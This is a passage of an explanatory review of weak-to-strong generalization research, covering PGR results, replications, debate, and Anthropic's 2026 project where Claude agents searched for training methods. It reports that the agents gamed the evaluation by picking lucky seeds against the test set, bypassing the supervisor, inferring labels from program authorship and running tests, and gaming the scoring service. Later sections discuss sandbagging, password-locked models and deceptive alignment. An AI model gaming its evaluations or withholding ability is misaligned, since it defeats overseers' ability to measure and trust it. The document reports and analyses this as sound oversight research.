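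The 10 to 20 point gain on reward modelling already accounts for the higher ceiling. PGR also rose when the supervisors went through the same step. Scores of 30–40% still depended on using the correct labels to decide when to stop training.

### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI tested several of these ideas on public models, with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B. It used 25 datasets: the 22 from the original study, a second version of one of them, and two others. Each model trained for three passes over its training data, with early stopping for the student.

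PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that had a usable gap, meaning the student beat its supervisor on each one. EleutherAI used the confidence loss by default, with α = 0.5, so these scores presumably include any improvement from it. Even so, getting this result with models from two different developers is good evidence that the basic effect doesn't depend on the GPT-4 family.

The evidence for the confidence loss itself is weaker. The loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but neither of EleutherAI's one-sided tests reached the usual 5% level. A paired t-test gave p = 0.135, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences, gave p = 0.079. A sign test, which counts wins and ignores their size, would give about 0.013. The difference between these results suggests that the loss helps slightly on most datasets and hurts more on a few. But the sign test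 may overstate the evidence, because it treats the datasets as independent and some are closely related.

A small effect is also to be expected from the original curves. EleutherAI estimates that pretraining compute grows with the square of a model's parameter count, so a student 16 times as large as its supervisor had about 256 times the compute. In the original experiments, the confidence loss made little difference at a compute gap of that size. The replication therefore doesn't test the headline result, the rise to nearly 80%, which came from a gap of seven orders of magnitude.

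The other changes mostly failed:

- **Strong-to-strong training.** The trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the model trained on the new labels. Two rounds of this gave no consistent improvement.
- **Other losses.** One version of the confidence loss used the student's probabilities without hardening them, which amounts to a penalty on uncertainty. Another loss skipped examples on which the student was already confident. Neither was convincingly better than plain cross-entropy.
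- **Simple classifiers on the student's activations.** EleutherAI fitted nearest-neighbour and logistic-regression classifiers to the pretrained student's activations and the weak labels. They tried using the classifiers' predictions directly, training the student on those predictions, and dropping the roughly 10% of examples where classifier and weak label disagreed most. All three did poorly on many datasets and beat the ordinary student on only a few.

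Burns and colleagues also tested several methods that did not improve on plain fine-tuning: stronger weight decay, dropout, updating the model through a small number of parameters, averaging weights over training, and training for consistent answers to rephrased questions. They did not fully tune each method, so these results are only weak evidence that the methods don't help.

EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. This is doubtful, because several methods have since recovered substantially more of the gap in open models on similar data.

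### Choosing which labels to use

The confidence loss gives weight to the student's own answer on every question. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes a method that uses the student's answer only where it is probably correct. A trained classifier estimates the probability that the student will answer each question correctly. Questions above 0.8 get the student's own label, and the rest keep the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

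The experiments used Qwen-14B as the student and three yes/no datasets: SciQ (science exam questions), BoolQ (questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (commonsense reading). The table gives the PGR for plain fine-tuning, the selective method and two other losses.

| Supervisor | Dataset | Plain | Confidence loss | Reverse KL | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46.0% | 61.0% | 48.1% | 64.8% |
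| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 3.9% | −10.8% | 5.5% | 14.9% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21.4% | 27.5% | 30.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 44.8% | 59.4% | 50.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 17.6% | 32.9% | 33.7% | 40.7% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21.2% | 20.9% | 31.4% | 44.6% |

On BoolQ, the confidence loss helped with the better supervisor and hurt with the worse one, the reverse of what the GPT-4 experiments would suggest. With GPT-2 as supervisor, the student trained without the loss was only 65.9% accurate, so about a third of the answers the loss reinforced were wrong. Adding the loss lowered the student's accuracy to 62.2%, below GPT-2's 64.9%.

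The reverse KL loss beat plain fine-tuning in all six rows, though by only a point or two in some. It allows the student to settle on one answer, whereas ordinary cross-entropy trains it to reproduce the supervisor's uncertainty. The selective method had the highest score in every row, but its classifier needs correct answers from another dataset, such as school science questions, so it uses more reliable information than plain fine-tuning does. For a superhuman model, that classifier would have to generalize from questions people can check to questions they can't.

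Researchers can also select reasoning problems by how consistently the supervisor answers them. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had the supervisor write ten solutions to each maths problem and took the most common final answer as the label. They used the share of solutions that gave this answer as a measure of confidence and discarded problems below a threshold. Label accuracy rose steadily with the threshold.

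The student's performance did not rise with stricter filtering, which left mostly easy problems. The average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale, and counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% of the data to 4.3%. Shi and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which the trained student answers the discarded problems. They put its consistent answers into the training set and train a fresh copy of the strong model on everything.

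With Llama 3 8B supervising Llama 3 70B, performance gap recovered (PGR) on school maths problems rose from 7% with plain fine-tuning to 99% after filtering and 121% after the second stage. On harder competition problems, it rose from 36% to 113% and then 121% over the same steps. DeepSeek models also improved on the two datasets, to 90% and 127%.

The students that recovered more than 100% of the performance gap beat their ceiling models by small margins. On school maths, the published accuracies imply that the supervisor scored about 74.8% and the ceiling model about 80.4%, while the best student scored 81.5%. On a test of 1,319 problems, that 1.1-point lead is about one standard error. The scores are also the best of several filtering thresholds, so they are somewhat optimistic. The 6.3-point improvement over plain fine-tuning is much more reliable.

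Burns and colleagues tried something similar on language tasks and chess, training only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This filtering helped when weak labels were about 60% accurate and stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. Agreement among ten full solutions may be a better sign that a label is correct than a single probability. Shi and colleagues' second stage also puts difficult problems back, which a simple cut-off does not do.

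### Debate and ensembles

Debate and weak-to-strong training can work together. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) had two copies of Qwen-14B argue for opposite answers to each question over three turns. They then trained four Qwen-7B supervisors on the questions and correct answers, giving each supervisor a different set of debate transcripts. Finally, they trained Qwen-14B on the average of the four supervisors' predictions.

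Debate raised PGR from 44% with plain fine-tuning to 76% on SciQ, from 51% to 69% on BoolQ and from 30% to 57% on CosmosQA. When the researchers replaced debate with a single adviser arguing for a randomly chosen answer, PGR was 44%, 46% and 35%, so a persuasive argument for one side helped little. An ensemble whose members used different debates also beat one whose members all used the same debate.

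The accuracy gains behind these scores are modest. The ceiling was only 2.3 to 3.9 points above the supervisor on these datasets, and the debate method beat plain fine-tuning by 0.6 to 1.1 points. A fourth dataset, of human preferences, gave a PGR of 70%, but that score is meaningless because every model was performing at about chance on a yes/no task, with the supervisor at 48.8% and the ceiling at 50.8%.

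The researchers also measured PGR from the accuracy of a supervisor that had no debates to read, so any benefit from improving the supervisor counts as recovered gap. This is reasonable for judging whether the whole procedure works, but PGR then no longer measures only generalization beyond the labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* similarly measures PGR for ensembles from the average accuracy of the individual supervisors.

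Sang and colleagues' results show that a supervisor can improve without improving its student, so the measured gain can depend on which supervisor is the baseline. On SciQ, combining 17 GPT-2 small models raised the supervisor's accuracy from 66.1% to 68.9%. The largest student, GPT-2 XL, scored 68.2% whether a single model or the ensemble labelled its data. That is 2.1 points above the single supervisor but 0.7 below the ensemble. Boosting, in which each new supervisor concentrates on its predecessors' mistakes, barely improved the supervisor and slightly hurt the largest student.

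*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) doesn't report PGR, but it suggests when debate helps. It tests debate as a way of training a model on another AI's judgments. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, its verdicts held up better with each extra turn of debate. With a standard judge, a third turn gave no advantage over two. The researchers call the result a tentative positive sign for extra turns.

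*When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that the judge's recall was lower when the critic was wrong than when it was right. Recall fell from 90% to 56% in one pair of models, from 88% to 47% in another, and from 78% to 52% in a third. Some of the drop may occur because critics fail on harder questions. But if a judge follows a mistaken critic, a supervisor trained on debates could learn the strong model's mistakes and then teach them back to it.

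### Distilling what reinforcement learning changed

The phrase "weak-to-strong generalization" now also covers work that measures something other than performance gap recovered. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a small model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They compare its probabilities before and after that training, and use the logarithm of the ratio as a reward for a larger model. The larger model learns what the training changed in the small one without copying the small model's limitations. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* uses the same before-and-after contrast to generate better training examples for the stronger model.

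In Feng and colleagues' comparison with ordinary imitation, a 7-billion-parameter student initially scored 56.7% on a mathematics competition, and its small teacher scored 51.3%. Training the student to match the teacher lowered its score to about 50%, while training it on the contrast raised it to 63.1%.

These figures can't be converted into PGR because Feng and colleagues report improvement over the student's own starting point, not over the supervisor, and train no ceiling model on correct labels. Their experiment tests whether a developer can run compute-intensive training once on a small model and reuse the result. It doesn't test whether a student can overcome wrong labels, because the small model learned from verified answers. One student improved about as much in four hours on eight GPUs as an earlier project had achieved in at least a week on 32.

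### Whether any method works across tasks

None of the three original methods has improved results on all three of language tasks, chess and reward modelling. Bootstrapping is the only one that Burns and colleagues report trying on all three, and it clearly helped on one. The selective method and the reverse KL loss beat plain fine-tuning in every comparison, but they were compared only on yes/no questions and with a single student model. Shi and colleagues tested their filtering only on mathematics. The filter that Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested has perhaps worked on the widest range of tasks. Its results were close to the ceiling on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and chess, though not on the human preference data, where plain fine-tuning did worst.

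*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses two common approaches, training the strong model on weak labels and having the strong model improve the labels first. In the paper's mathematical model, both give biased estimates of the target, so more data does not bring the strong model to the right answer. Another procedure does converge in that mathematical model, but the paper concludes that the field still needs one that is practical for language models.

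No single method works for every task, so someone has to choose one for each, and the experimenters could do this only because they had correct labels. The confidence loss made the BoolQ student worse than its supervisor, but no one could have seen this from the weak labels, and lower agreement with the supervisor wouldn't have shown whether the student was better or worse. An overseer without correct labels would have to choose by analogy with tasks that people can check. That analogy could mislead, since the BoolQ result changed sign when only the supervisor changed.

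## What happened when AI agents optimised the score

Finding a good training method takes many experiments. In April 2026 Wen and colleagues published the results of a project, hosted by Anthropic, in which AI agents ran them. PGR suits this kind of automation because an agent can get a score for each idea without asking a person. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the paper that introduced PGR, was one of the project's five researchers.

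### The task and the human baseline

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an assistant model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with eight times as many. Both are small enough that a fine-tuning run takes less than two hours, which let the agents try many ideas. As in most experiments with open models, the gap between supervisor and student was much narrower than the widest gap tested in 2023.

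Wen and colleagues built three yes/no tasks. In chat preference, a model judges which of two replies is better. In mathematics and code, it judges whether a proposed solution is correct. Each task has a familiar and an unfamiliar test set. The chat preference training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the unfamiliar test questions came from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The unfamiliar mathematics questions came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, and the unfamiliar code questions were harder problems from the collection that supplied the training data.

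The researchers tried to make the tasks hard to game. They checked that a model could not solve them from memorised pretraining data alone, and they balanced right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty so that a model could not guess the label from a problem's difficulty.

Two of the researchers then spent seven days tuning four existing methods. The first was plain fine-tuning, and the second trained the student only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about. The third drew out the student's own answers without labels. The fourth used reinforcement learning to train the student to write critiques that helped the supervisor. The best PGR on chat preference was 0.23, and most baselines on the three tasks scored around 0.2. These scores are close to the 2023 results for reward modelling.

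### Nine agents and 800 hours

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an isolated workspace, helper code for training models and the researchers' baseline implementations. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and could download each other's code. The researchers did not prescribe a workflow, because in earlier trials a fixed sequence of steps had made the agents perform worse.

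After five days and 800 agent-hours, the agents' best PGR on chat preference was 0.97. Computing and model use cost about $18,000.

The comparison with the human baseline favours the agents. Two people working every hour of a seven-day week would log 336 hours, less than half the agents' total. The people tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents started from that work and could invent new methods. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an improvement over a "bounded human comparison". The experiment is good evidence that the baselines had left much of the student's ability unused, but weaker evidence of how people would have done with the same time and freedom.

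The researchers also influenced the search by giving each agent a different short, vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Agents without these directions soon converged on a few ideas, mostly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic, they still reached almost three times the human baseline.

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail:

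| Method | PGR | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search | 0.93 | Finds a pattern in the student's activations that reverses when the two replies swap places, gives more weight to weak labels that agree with it, then adjusts the student towards confident answers that don't depend on the order of the replies |
| Posterior label model | 0.78 | Estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each question and combines its label with the student's own opinion |
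| Overlap density | 0.75 | Trains on the half of the examples whose weak labels fit best with how the student's representations group them |
| Two-phase curriculum | 0.68 | Trains on the half of the labels the supervisor is most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate |
| Learnability smoothing | 0.62 | Softens the labels of examples on which the student's training error fell least |

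Most of these methods use information from the strong model to decide how far to trust each weak label. This elicits the strong model's existing ability more than it teaches the model, but it also makes the scores harder to compare with those for plain fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues deliberately allowed any way of eliciting that ability, including ways that don't rely on generalization from weak labels. Much of a PGR of 0.93 may therefore come from what the strong model could do without a supervisor.

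The curriculum is the exception, since it needs only the supervisor's labels and confidence. Its method resembles one of the human baselines, but it scored about three times as high as the best of them. Either the second phase matters a great deal, or a week was too short to tune the baselines well, or some of the agents' advantage came from repeated testing.

### The posterior label model

The posterior label model treats the supervisor's label as evidence about the right answer, with a weight that varies by question. The researchers later tried this method on a production model.

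For each pair of replies, A and B, the method first asks the untrained student which is better, using three wordings of the question and both orders of the replies. Each time, it records a margin, the log probability of choosing A minus the log probability of choosing B. The average of the six margins indicates which reply the student prefers, and their spread indicates how much that preference depends on the wording. The method converts the margins into a prior probability, π, that A is better.

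Next it estimates how reliable the supervisor is. Let *t* be the probability that the supervisor picks A when A is better, and *f* the probability that it picks A when B is better. Both vary from question to question. They depend on the supervisor's confidence, on the average and spread of the student's margins, and on whether the two models agree. No correct answers are available for measuring *t* and *f* directly, but together with the prior they imply how often the supervisor should pick A:

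P(supervisor picks A) = πt + (1 − π)f

The method chooses the version of *t* and *f* that makes the supervisor's actual labels most probable. It then applies Bayes' rule. If the supervisor picked A,

P(A is better) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

For example, suppose the student leans towards B (π = 0.3) and the supervisor picks A. If the supervisor is reliable on such questions (*t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1), the probability that A is better rises to 0.79. If the supervisor picks A half the time whichever reply is better, its label carries no information and the probability stays at 0.3.

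The method then sharpens these probabilities where they are confident, softens them where they are uncertain, and fine-tunes the student on them instead of on the supervisor's labels. The trained student should be more accurate than it was at the start, so the method uses its new predictions to re-estimate *t* and *f*, recomputes the labels, and trains the student again. It does this twice. At test time the student answers alone.

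Like the confidence loss, the method weighs the student's opinion against the weak label, but it calculates the weighting separately for each question. It depends on the student already having an opinion. If π is 0.5 on every question, the first formula becomes (t + f)/2, and swapping *t* and *f* leaves it unchanged. It is then impossible to tell from the supervisor's labels whether the supervisor is usually right or usually wrong.

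### Transfer to mathematics, code and a production model

To test whether the methods worked beyond chat preference, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to the mathematics and code tasks. They could retune settings such as learning rates, but not add or remove components. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline for code. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before any training, and those were much weaker for code than for mathematics.

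The production trial used Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's own training infrastructure and a dataset of preferences about helpful chat replies. The researchers applied the posterior label model, and their best configuration improved performance on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points. Gaps on preference data are often narrow, so half a point can be a noticeable share of the gap, but this improvement was within the noise and may not be real.

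Wen and colleagues trace the failure to the first step of the method. They made the base model choose between A and B with a single letter, and its margins on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that their way of asking was at fault. They had not tried scoring longer pieces of text or letting the model reason before choosing. This explanation is plausible, because the method can do little when the student's prior is close to 0.5, but they have not tested it. They also give a more general reason, that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used in the search, and those features may be missing elsewhere.

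Anthropic says this trial tested the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. But the method that Wen and colleagues name had a PGR of 0.78, while the best method had 0.97. Nobody has reported a production trial of the best method, so this trial is weaker evidence against the agents' results than the coverage suggests. It is also no evidence that the best method works at that scale.

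### Searching against one test

With unlimited submissions, the agents could use the test set as a validation set. An agent could then raise its score without improving its method, by training it many times with different random seeds and keeping the best result. The seed determines things like the order of the training examples, so each run produces a slightly different model. Suppose the method's average PGR is 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds. PGR varies by that much if the student's accuracy varies by one percentage point and the performance gap is 20 points. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 runs will average about 0.58, the best of 100 about 0.63 and the best of 1,000 about 0.66.

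If the gap were only five points, the same variation in accuracy would give PGR a standard deviation of 0.2. For a method that recovers half the gap, the best of 100 runs would then have a PGR of about 1.0 on average, so the method would appear to recover the whole gap.

Some of this increase is real, because a lucky seed can produce a model that is also slightly better on new questions. The rest comes from the particular questions in the test and disappears on others. Either way, the best score overstates what another team would get by running the method once.

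Some agents went further than picking a seed. Wen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an agent tried many seeds, kept the model with the best score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. Each round of selection used information about the correct answers, and training passed some of that information on to the next generation.

Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten across hundreds of hours of search. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully but still exploited the test in the same ways.

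Wen and colleagues also looked for another sign of overfitting, an accumulation of tricks that work only on one dataset. The methods became more complex early in the search, as PGR rose, but complexity then stayed about the same while PGR kept rising. Accumulated tricks are therefore an unlikely explanation for the later gains. This doesn't rule out selection, since an agent can try new seeds or settings without adding code.

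### Answers that bypassed the supervisor

On the mathematics and code tasks, agents found ways to score well without using the supervisor. The mathematics task included several proposed solutions to each problem, and the answer that appeared most often was usually correct. One agent therefore ignored the supervisor and had the student mark the most common answer as right.

In a hypothetical example, the supervisor is 60% accurate on such a task and the ceiling model is 80% accurate. If labelling solutions by the most common answer is right for 78% of them, that rule alone has a PGR of 0.9. This score would show nothing about whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, because the rule doesn't use the supervisor.

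For the code task, the researchers mixed programs by many language models so that no single model's style would reveal the label. An agent worked out how to group the programs by the model that had probably written them, and which groups contained more correct programs. Other agents wrote tests for the programs and ran them, which gave the labels directly. Agents also gamed the scoring service.

None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. The researchers therefore ran the main search on chat preference, which was harder to exploit, and kept the other tasks for testing transfer. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the set-up. Catching so many is reassuring, but the exploits kept surprising them, so they may have missed others.

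A second test set from a different source did not reliably reveal the problem. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on the unfamiliar questions, probably because the researchers had assembled both test sets in much the same way, so both contained the patterns. New questions expose a method that has memorised a particular test, but a shortcut can still work if the new test is built the same way.

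These results limit the use of PGR as an indicator. Burns and colleagues usually recovered about 10% of the gap in reward modelling in 2023, and the agents recovered 97% on a similar task in 2026. The increase is weak evidence of rapid progress in oversight, because the models, the gap, the permitted methods and the amount of search all changed. The score of 0.23 on the agents' task and models shows how much the methods and search matter. Anyone forecasting PGR would have to fix these conditions beforehand, including how often researchers may check their results against the test.

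### The case for taking the result seriously

Supporters of this research can accept all of this and still think the April result important. Wen and colleagues argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help with problems that have no automatic score. Anthropic gives the example of training agents to plan research projects. A plan is harder to grade than a set of yes/no answers, but if weak supervision reliably brought out a strong model's judgment, rough human assessments might be enough to train it. Better agents could then work on harder alignment problems, which would make $18,000 a very small cost by comparison.

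They also answer the charge of overfitting by testing each method on datasets that played no part in the search. Their strongest evidence is the score of 0.94 on mathematics. Picking lucky seeds on chat preference can't produce a high score on mathematics, so the best method must capture something that holds for more than one task. The mathematics data contained a shortcut, but the agents had developed this method on another task, so they had no reason to exploit it. Retuning the settings may have raised the score somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain most of the difference between 0.94 and baselines around 0.2.

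Transfer to a new task is only part of a general solution. Both tests used the same two models as the search, so a method that depends on those models' peculiarities could pass. The best method left more than half the gap unrecovered on code, the task closest to the million-line program that Burns and colleagues worried about. The scores of 0.94 and 0.47 are more informative about oversight than the headline 0.97, because the search did not optimise them.

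### Reception and the August follow-up

In issue 454 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark called the experiment a very early sign that AI research could be automated. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is not a neutral reader, but he reported the failed production trial and pointed out that people had supplied the diversity of ideas. He thought the most important ability the agents lacked was choosing good research directions.

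Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. They cite the experiment as an example of the early stage of automation, in which agents optimise a measure of alignment and people decide what the results mean. People also have to judge whether a model is "Goodharting" the measure, which means raising the number without improving what it is meant to track. At a later stage, they expect agents to invent measures like PGR themselves. They argue that optimisation makes mistakes harder to find, because those that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Wen and colleagues say that people can still understand the agents' ideas and check them in far less time than it takes to devise them, though they expect this to change if researchers reward only the outcome.

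Kirgis and colleagues examined whether agents can do research without a score to guide them. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing, then asked the researchers who wrote those papers to review the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had committed early to weak approaches, and they mostly responded to criticism from automated reviewers by adding caveats. The evidence is limited, because there were only two papers and the researchers knew that an AI had written them, but it suggests that PGR was a large part of why the April search succeeded, since agents could use it to see quickly which ideas to abandon.

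No independent replication of the April result was known as of early October 2026. The code and datasets are public, so other groups could repeat the search or test the best method on new pairs of models.

In August, Anthropic published its own follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed, so it did not involve a weak supervisor. For each behaviour, the agents optimised three to five benchmarks at once, and the researchers kept another hidden for testing. The top methods beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. When the agents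 optimised only one benchmark, the results did not generalise.

The agents' best methods also beat proposals from 28 human researchers, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Each agent score was the best of about 150, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases it upwards. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

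## Where the experiments differ from supervising a superhuman model

The April search, like nearly all the experiments before it, used a small model as the supervisor. How well such results apply to people supervising superhuman systems depends on how much the small model resembles a person and how much the large one resembles a superhuman system. Burns and colleagues thought their set-up removed one of the main differences between earlier research and that future problem, but they named two that remained and thought both could make their results too optimistic.

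### Models that can predict people

A superhuman model will probably have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it would know a great deal about what people think and say, including their common mistakes. If developers train it on human labels, it could fit those labels very well by predicting what a person would answer. The students in the experiments had not been pretrained to predict a small model's answers, and the larger students copied their supervisors' errors less than the smaller ones did. With human supervisors, larger models could instead copy more errors, since they are likely to be better at predicting people.

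Paul Christiano and colleagues had raised this concern in 2022, in their work on a theoretical problem they named Eliciting Latent Knowledge, which is how to get a superhuman model to reveal what it knows, even under worst-case assumptions about how it works. One way to fail is to produce a "human simulator", a model that says what a human would say instead of giving its own best prediction. Suppose a million-line program has a flaw that no reviewer would notice, but the model's internal representations encode it. A human simulator would call the program safe, because a reviewer would. Training on the reviewers' labels can't correct this, because the simulator already gives the answer those labels reward.

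Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version of the problem on their language tasks. They added the supervisor's answer ("correct" or "incorrect") to every prompt, then asked the student for its own view. The student could imitate its supervisor perfectly by repeating a word from the prompt. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 (± 0.003) with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 (± 0.108) with the confidence loss.

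The second drop is more worrying because the confidence loss is meant to stop students from copying. Early in training, before the loss has much weight, the student probably learns to repeat the label in the prompt. Its own answer then matches the weak label, so the loss reinforces the copying. The loss still helped on several tasks, which fits a spread more than twice as large as the average.

The experiment shows that the scores of 0.2 and 0.8 depended on the supervisor being hard to imitate. It doesn't show how badly human supervision would do, because a real superhuman model won't have a rater's opinion in its prompt and would have to work out what a person would say.

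EleutherAI describes the same contest in Bayesian terms. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's own rule than for the correct one, but the student starts out favouring the correct one. The number of labels needed to reverse that preference depends heavily on how well the student can imitate the supervisor. In an invented example, the labels are right 80% of the time, and the student starts out favouring the correct rule with random mistakes over imitation by a million to one. If its best imitation predicts 95% of the supervisor's labels, the odds turn against the correct rule after about 46 examples. If its best imitation predicts only 81%, that takes about 970 examples. Real training isn't exact Bayesian inference, and students that see many thousands of labels still don't become perfect imitators. But a model that predicts people very well would be closer to the 95% case.

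Some theory supports the worry about training too hard. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) derive upper and lower bounds on the student's classification error. They conclude that over-optimising on weak labels can make the student rely on them too much, and that the supervisor's probabilities should match how often it is right. Stopping training early is the obvious remedy, but an overseer without correct answers doesn't know when to stop.

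Burns and colleagues hope that developers can recognise the right kind of generalization without correct labels. A student that has learned the task should disagree with its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, give answers that are consistent with each other, and need little change from its pretrained state. Needing little change is less useful for ruling out a model that simulates human judgments, because pretraining on human writing may make it just as natural for a model to give human opinions as to give the truth. Consistency looks more promising because people contradict themselves, so a model that simulated them faithfully would too. But a model could also learn to simulate an unusually careful person.

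### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Seeing similar questions in pretraining may have made the language tasks easy for the models, but nobody has written down superhuman answers for a model to learn from. A superhuman model might acquire its most important abilities through reinforcement learning or from raw data, and Burns and colleagues expect such abilities to be harder to elicit.

They offer the ImageNet experiment as a partial reply, since its students were pretrained without classification labels and still beat their supervisor. But the pretraining photographs showed the same sorts of objects that the categories name, and people recognise those objects easily. The experiment therefore elicited knowledge that the model had never seen in words, rather than knowledge that no person has.

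Burns and colleagues also conjecture that exposure to similar text in pretraining improves the results of prompting more than those of fine-tuning. A model prompted with a few examples continues the text in a plausible way, which works well if similar text exists. Fine-tuning rewards the model for giving the right answer, however it came to know it. If they are right, the largest models' success when prompted with only five weakly labelled examples is among the results least likely to carry over to superhuman models.

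The 2023 students had only been pretrained, and Burns and colleagues said they would update the set-up if pretraining stopped being the dominant approach. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but the student in the April 2026 search was still a base model. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* notes that its weak and strong models differ only in size, whereas future models may also differ in how they reason and plan. A more relevant experiment would use reinforcement learning to teach a model a skill absent from its text data, then test whether weak labels could bring it out. The student could be a program that learned chess only by playing against itself.

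### Models that withhold ability or mislead

The argument for eliciting knowledge assumes that the model has the knowledge and that nothing in the model works against eliciting it. Burns and colleagues explicitly assume that base models will be "highly intelligent but not highly agentic", with no long-term goals of their own, and so will not be deceptively aligned. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training to serve some other goal, which it pursues later. They plan to use the abilities of a capable but harmless base model to build an aligned system, which may itself be an agent.

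PGR can be misleadingly high if fine-tuning on correct labels doesn't bring out the model's full ability, because the strong ceiling comes from the same model as the student. For example, suppose a supervisor is 60% accurate and a large model could reach 90%, but the model withholds ability and reaches only 70% after fine-tuning on correct labels. A student that scores 68% then has a PGR of 0.8, but the three measurements would not reveal that it has recovered only 27% of the gap between the supervisor and the model's full ability.

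Training on correct labels may often be enough to bring out hidden ability, in which case the ceiling is sound. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered those abilities without the password, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow area. Reinforcement learning was less reliable, but it also worked in many cases if someone could judge the quality of the answers. These results are more reassuring about the ceiling than about the student, since a weak supervisor offers neither good demonstrations nor reliable judgments. The locked models were also a simple case, because the researchers created the gap between ability and behaviour themselves, and it may not resemble one that arises naturally.

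Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, studied where a student makes mistakes when a second goal conflicts with the supervisor's. The supervisor's goal was harmlessness, and it labelled which of two replies was less harmful. The researchers trained each student once on these labels alone and once with a conflicting goal added, either a reward for leaning towards the harmful reply or additional data about helpfulness. They then collected the test questions that the student got right after the first training and wrong after the second.

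The "deception score" is the share of the answers spoiled by the conflicting goal that are in the supervisor's blind spot. A question is in the blind spot if a strong model trained on correct labels gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.75 and the supervisor gives it less than 0.75.

In the reward-modelling experiments, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some were over 0.5 when the smallest GPT-2 model was the supervisor. They were higher with more capable students and lower with more capable supervisors. The students still beat their supervisors in most cases, so PGR can be positive despite this pattern. The result was similar when the supervisor gave only its choice between the two replies, without a probability. Training only on labels that were correct and confident did not reduce the scores, but putting an intermediate model between supervisor and student reduced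 them to a limited extent.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the strong model perceives where the supervisor's knowledge ends and prefers to misbehave beyond that point. Part of the result has a simpler explanation. In the version with an explicit reward for harmful answers, the reward applies only when the student already leans towards the harmful reply. Let *q* be the supervisor's probability for the harmless reply and *p* the student's. With the conflict strength they used, 0.5, the total loss for such a student is lowest at

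p = q / 1.5

which is below one half whenever *q* is below 0.75. A student that leans the wrong way can therefore stay there if the supervisor was less than 75% confident, and the training pushes it back if the supervisor was more confident. The researchers used the same threshold of 0.75 to decide what the supervisor knows. The training objective thus steers errors into the blind spot, and the student needs no idea of what its supervisor knows.

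This calculation does not cover the experiments with helpfulness data, but an unsure or wrong label would presumably do less to counter a competing goal there too. The calculation also weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that stronger students are more inclined to deceive, which they base on the score rising faster than the blind spot's share of all questions. Suppose the supervisor is unsure about 60% of questions and all the spoiled answers fall among those. If the questions in this group that the student knows grow from 12% to 30% of all questions, the score rises from 0.2 to 0.5 with no change in the student's inclinations.

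The researchers found a similar pattern without any conflicting goal. They call that result ambiguous because the supervisor's labels are also more often wrong on questions that only the strong model can answer. None of these experiments shows that a model intends to mislead anyone. Whatever the cause, the location of the errors is still a problem for oversight, because a supervisor is least likely to notice mistakes on questions it doesn't understand.

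### Averages and rare failures

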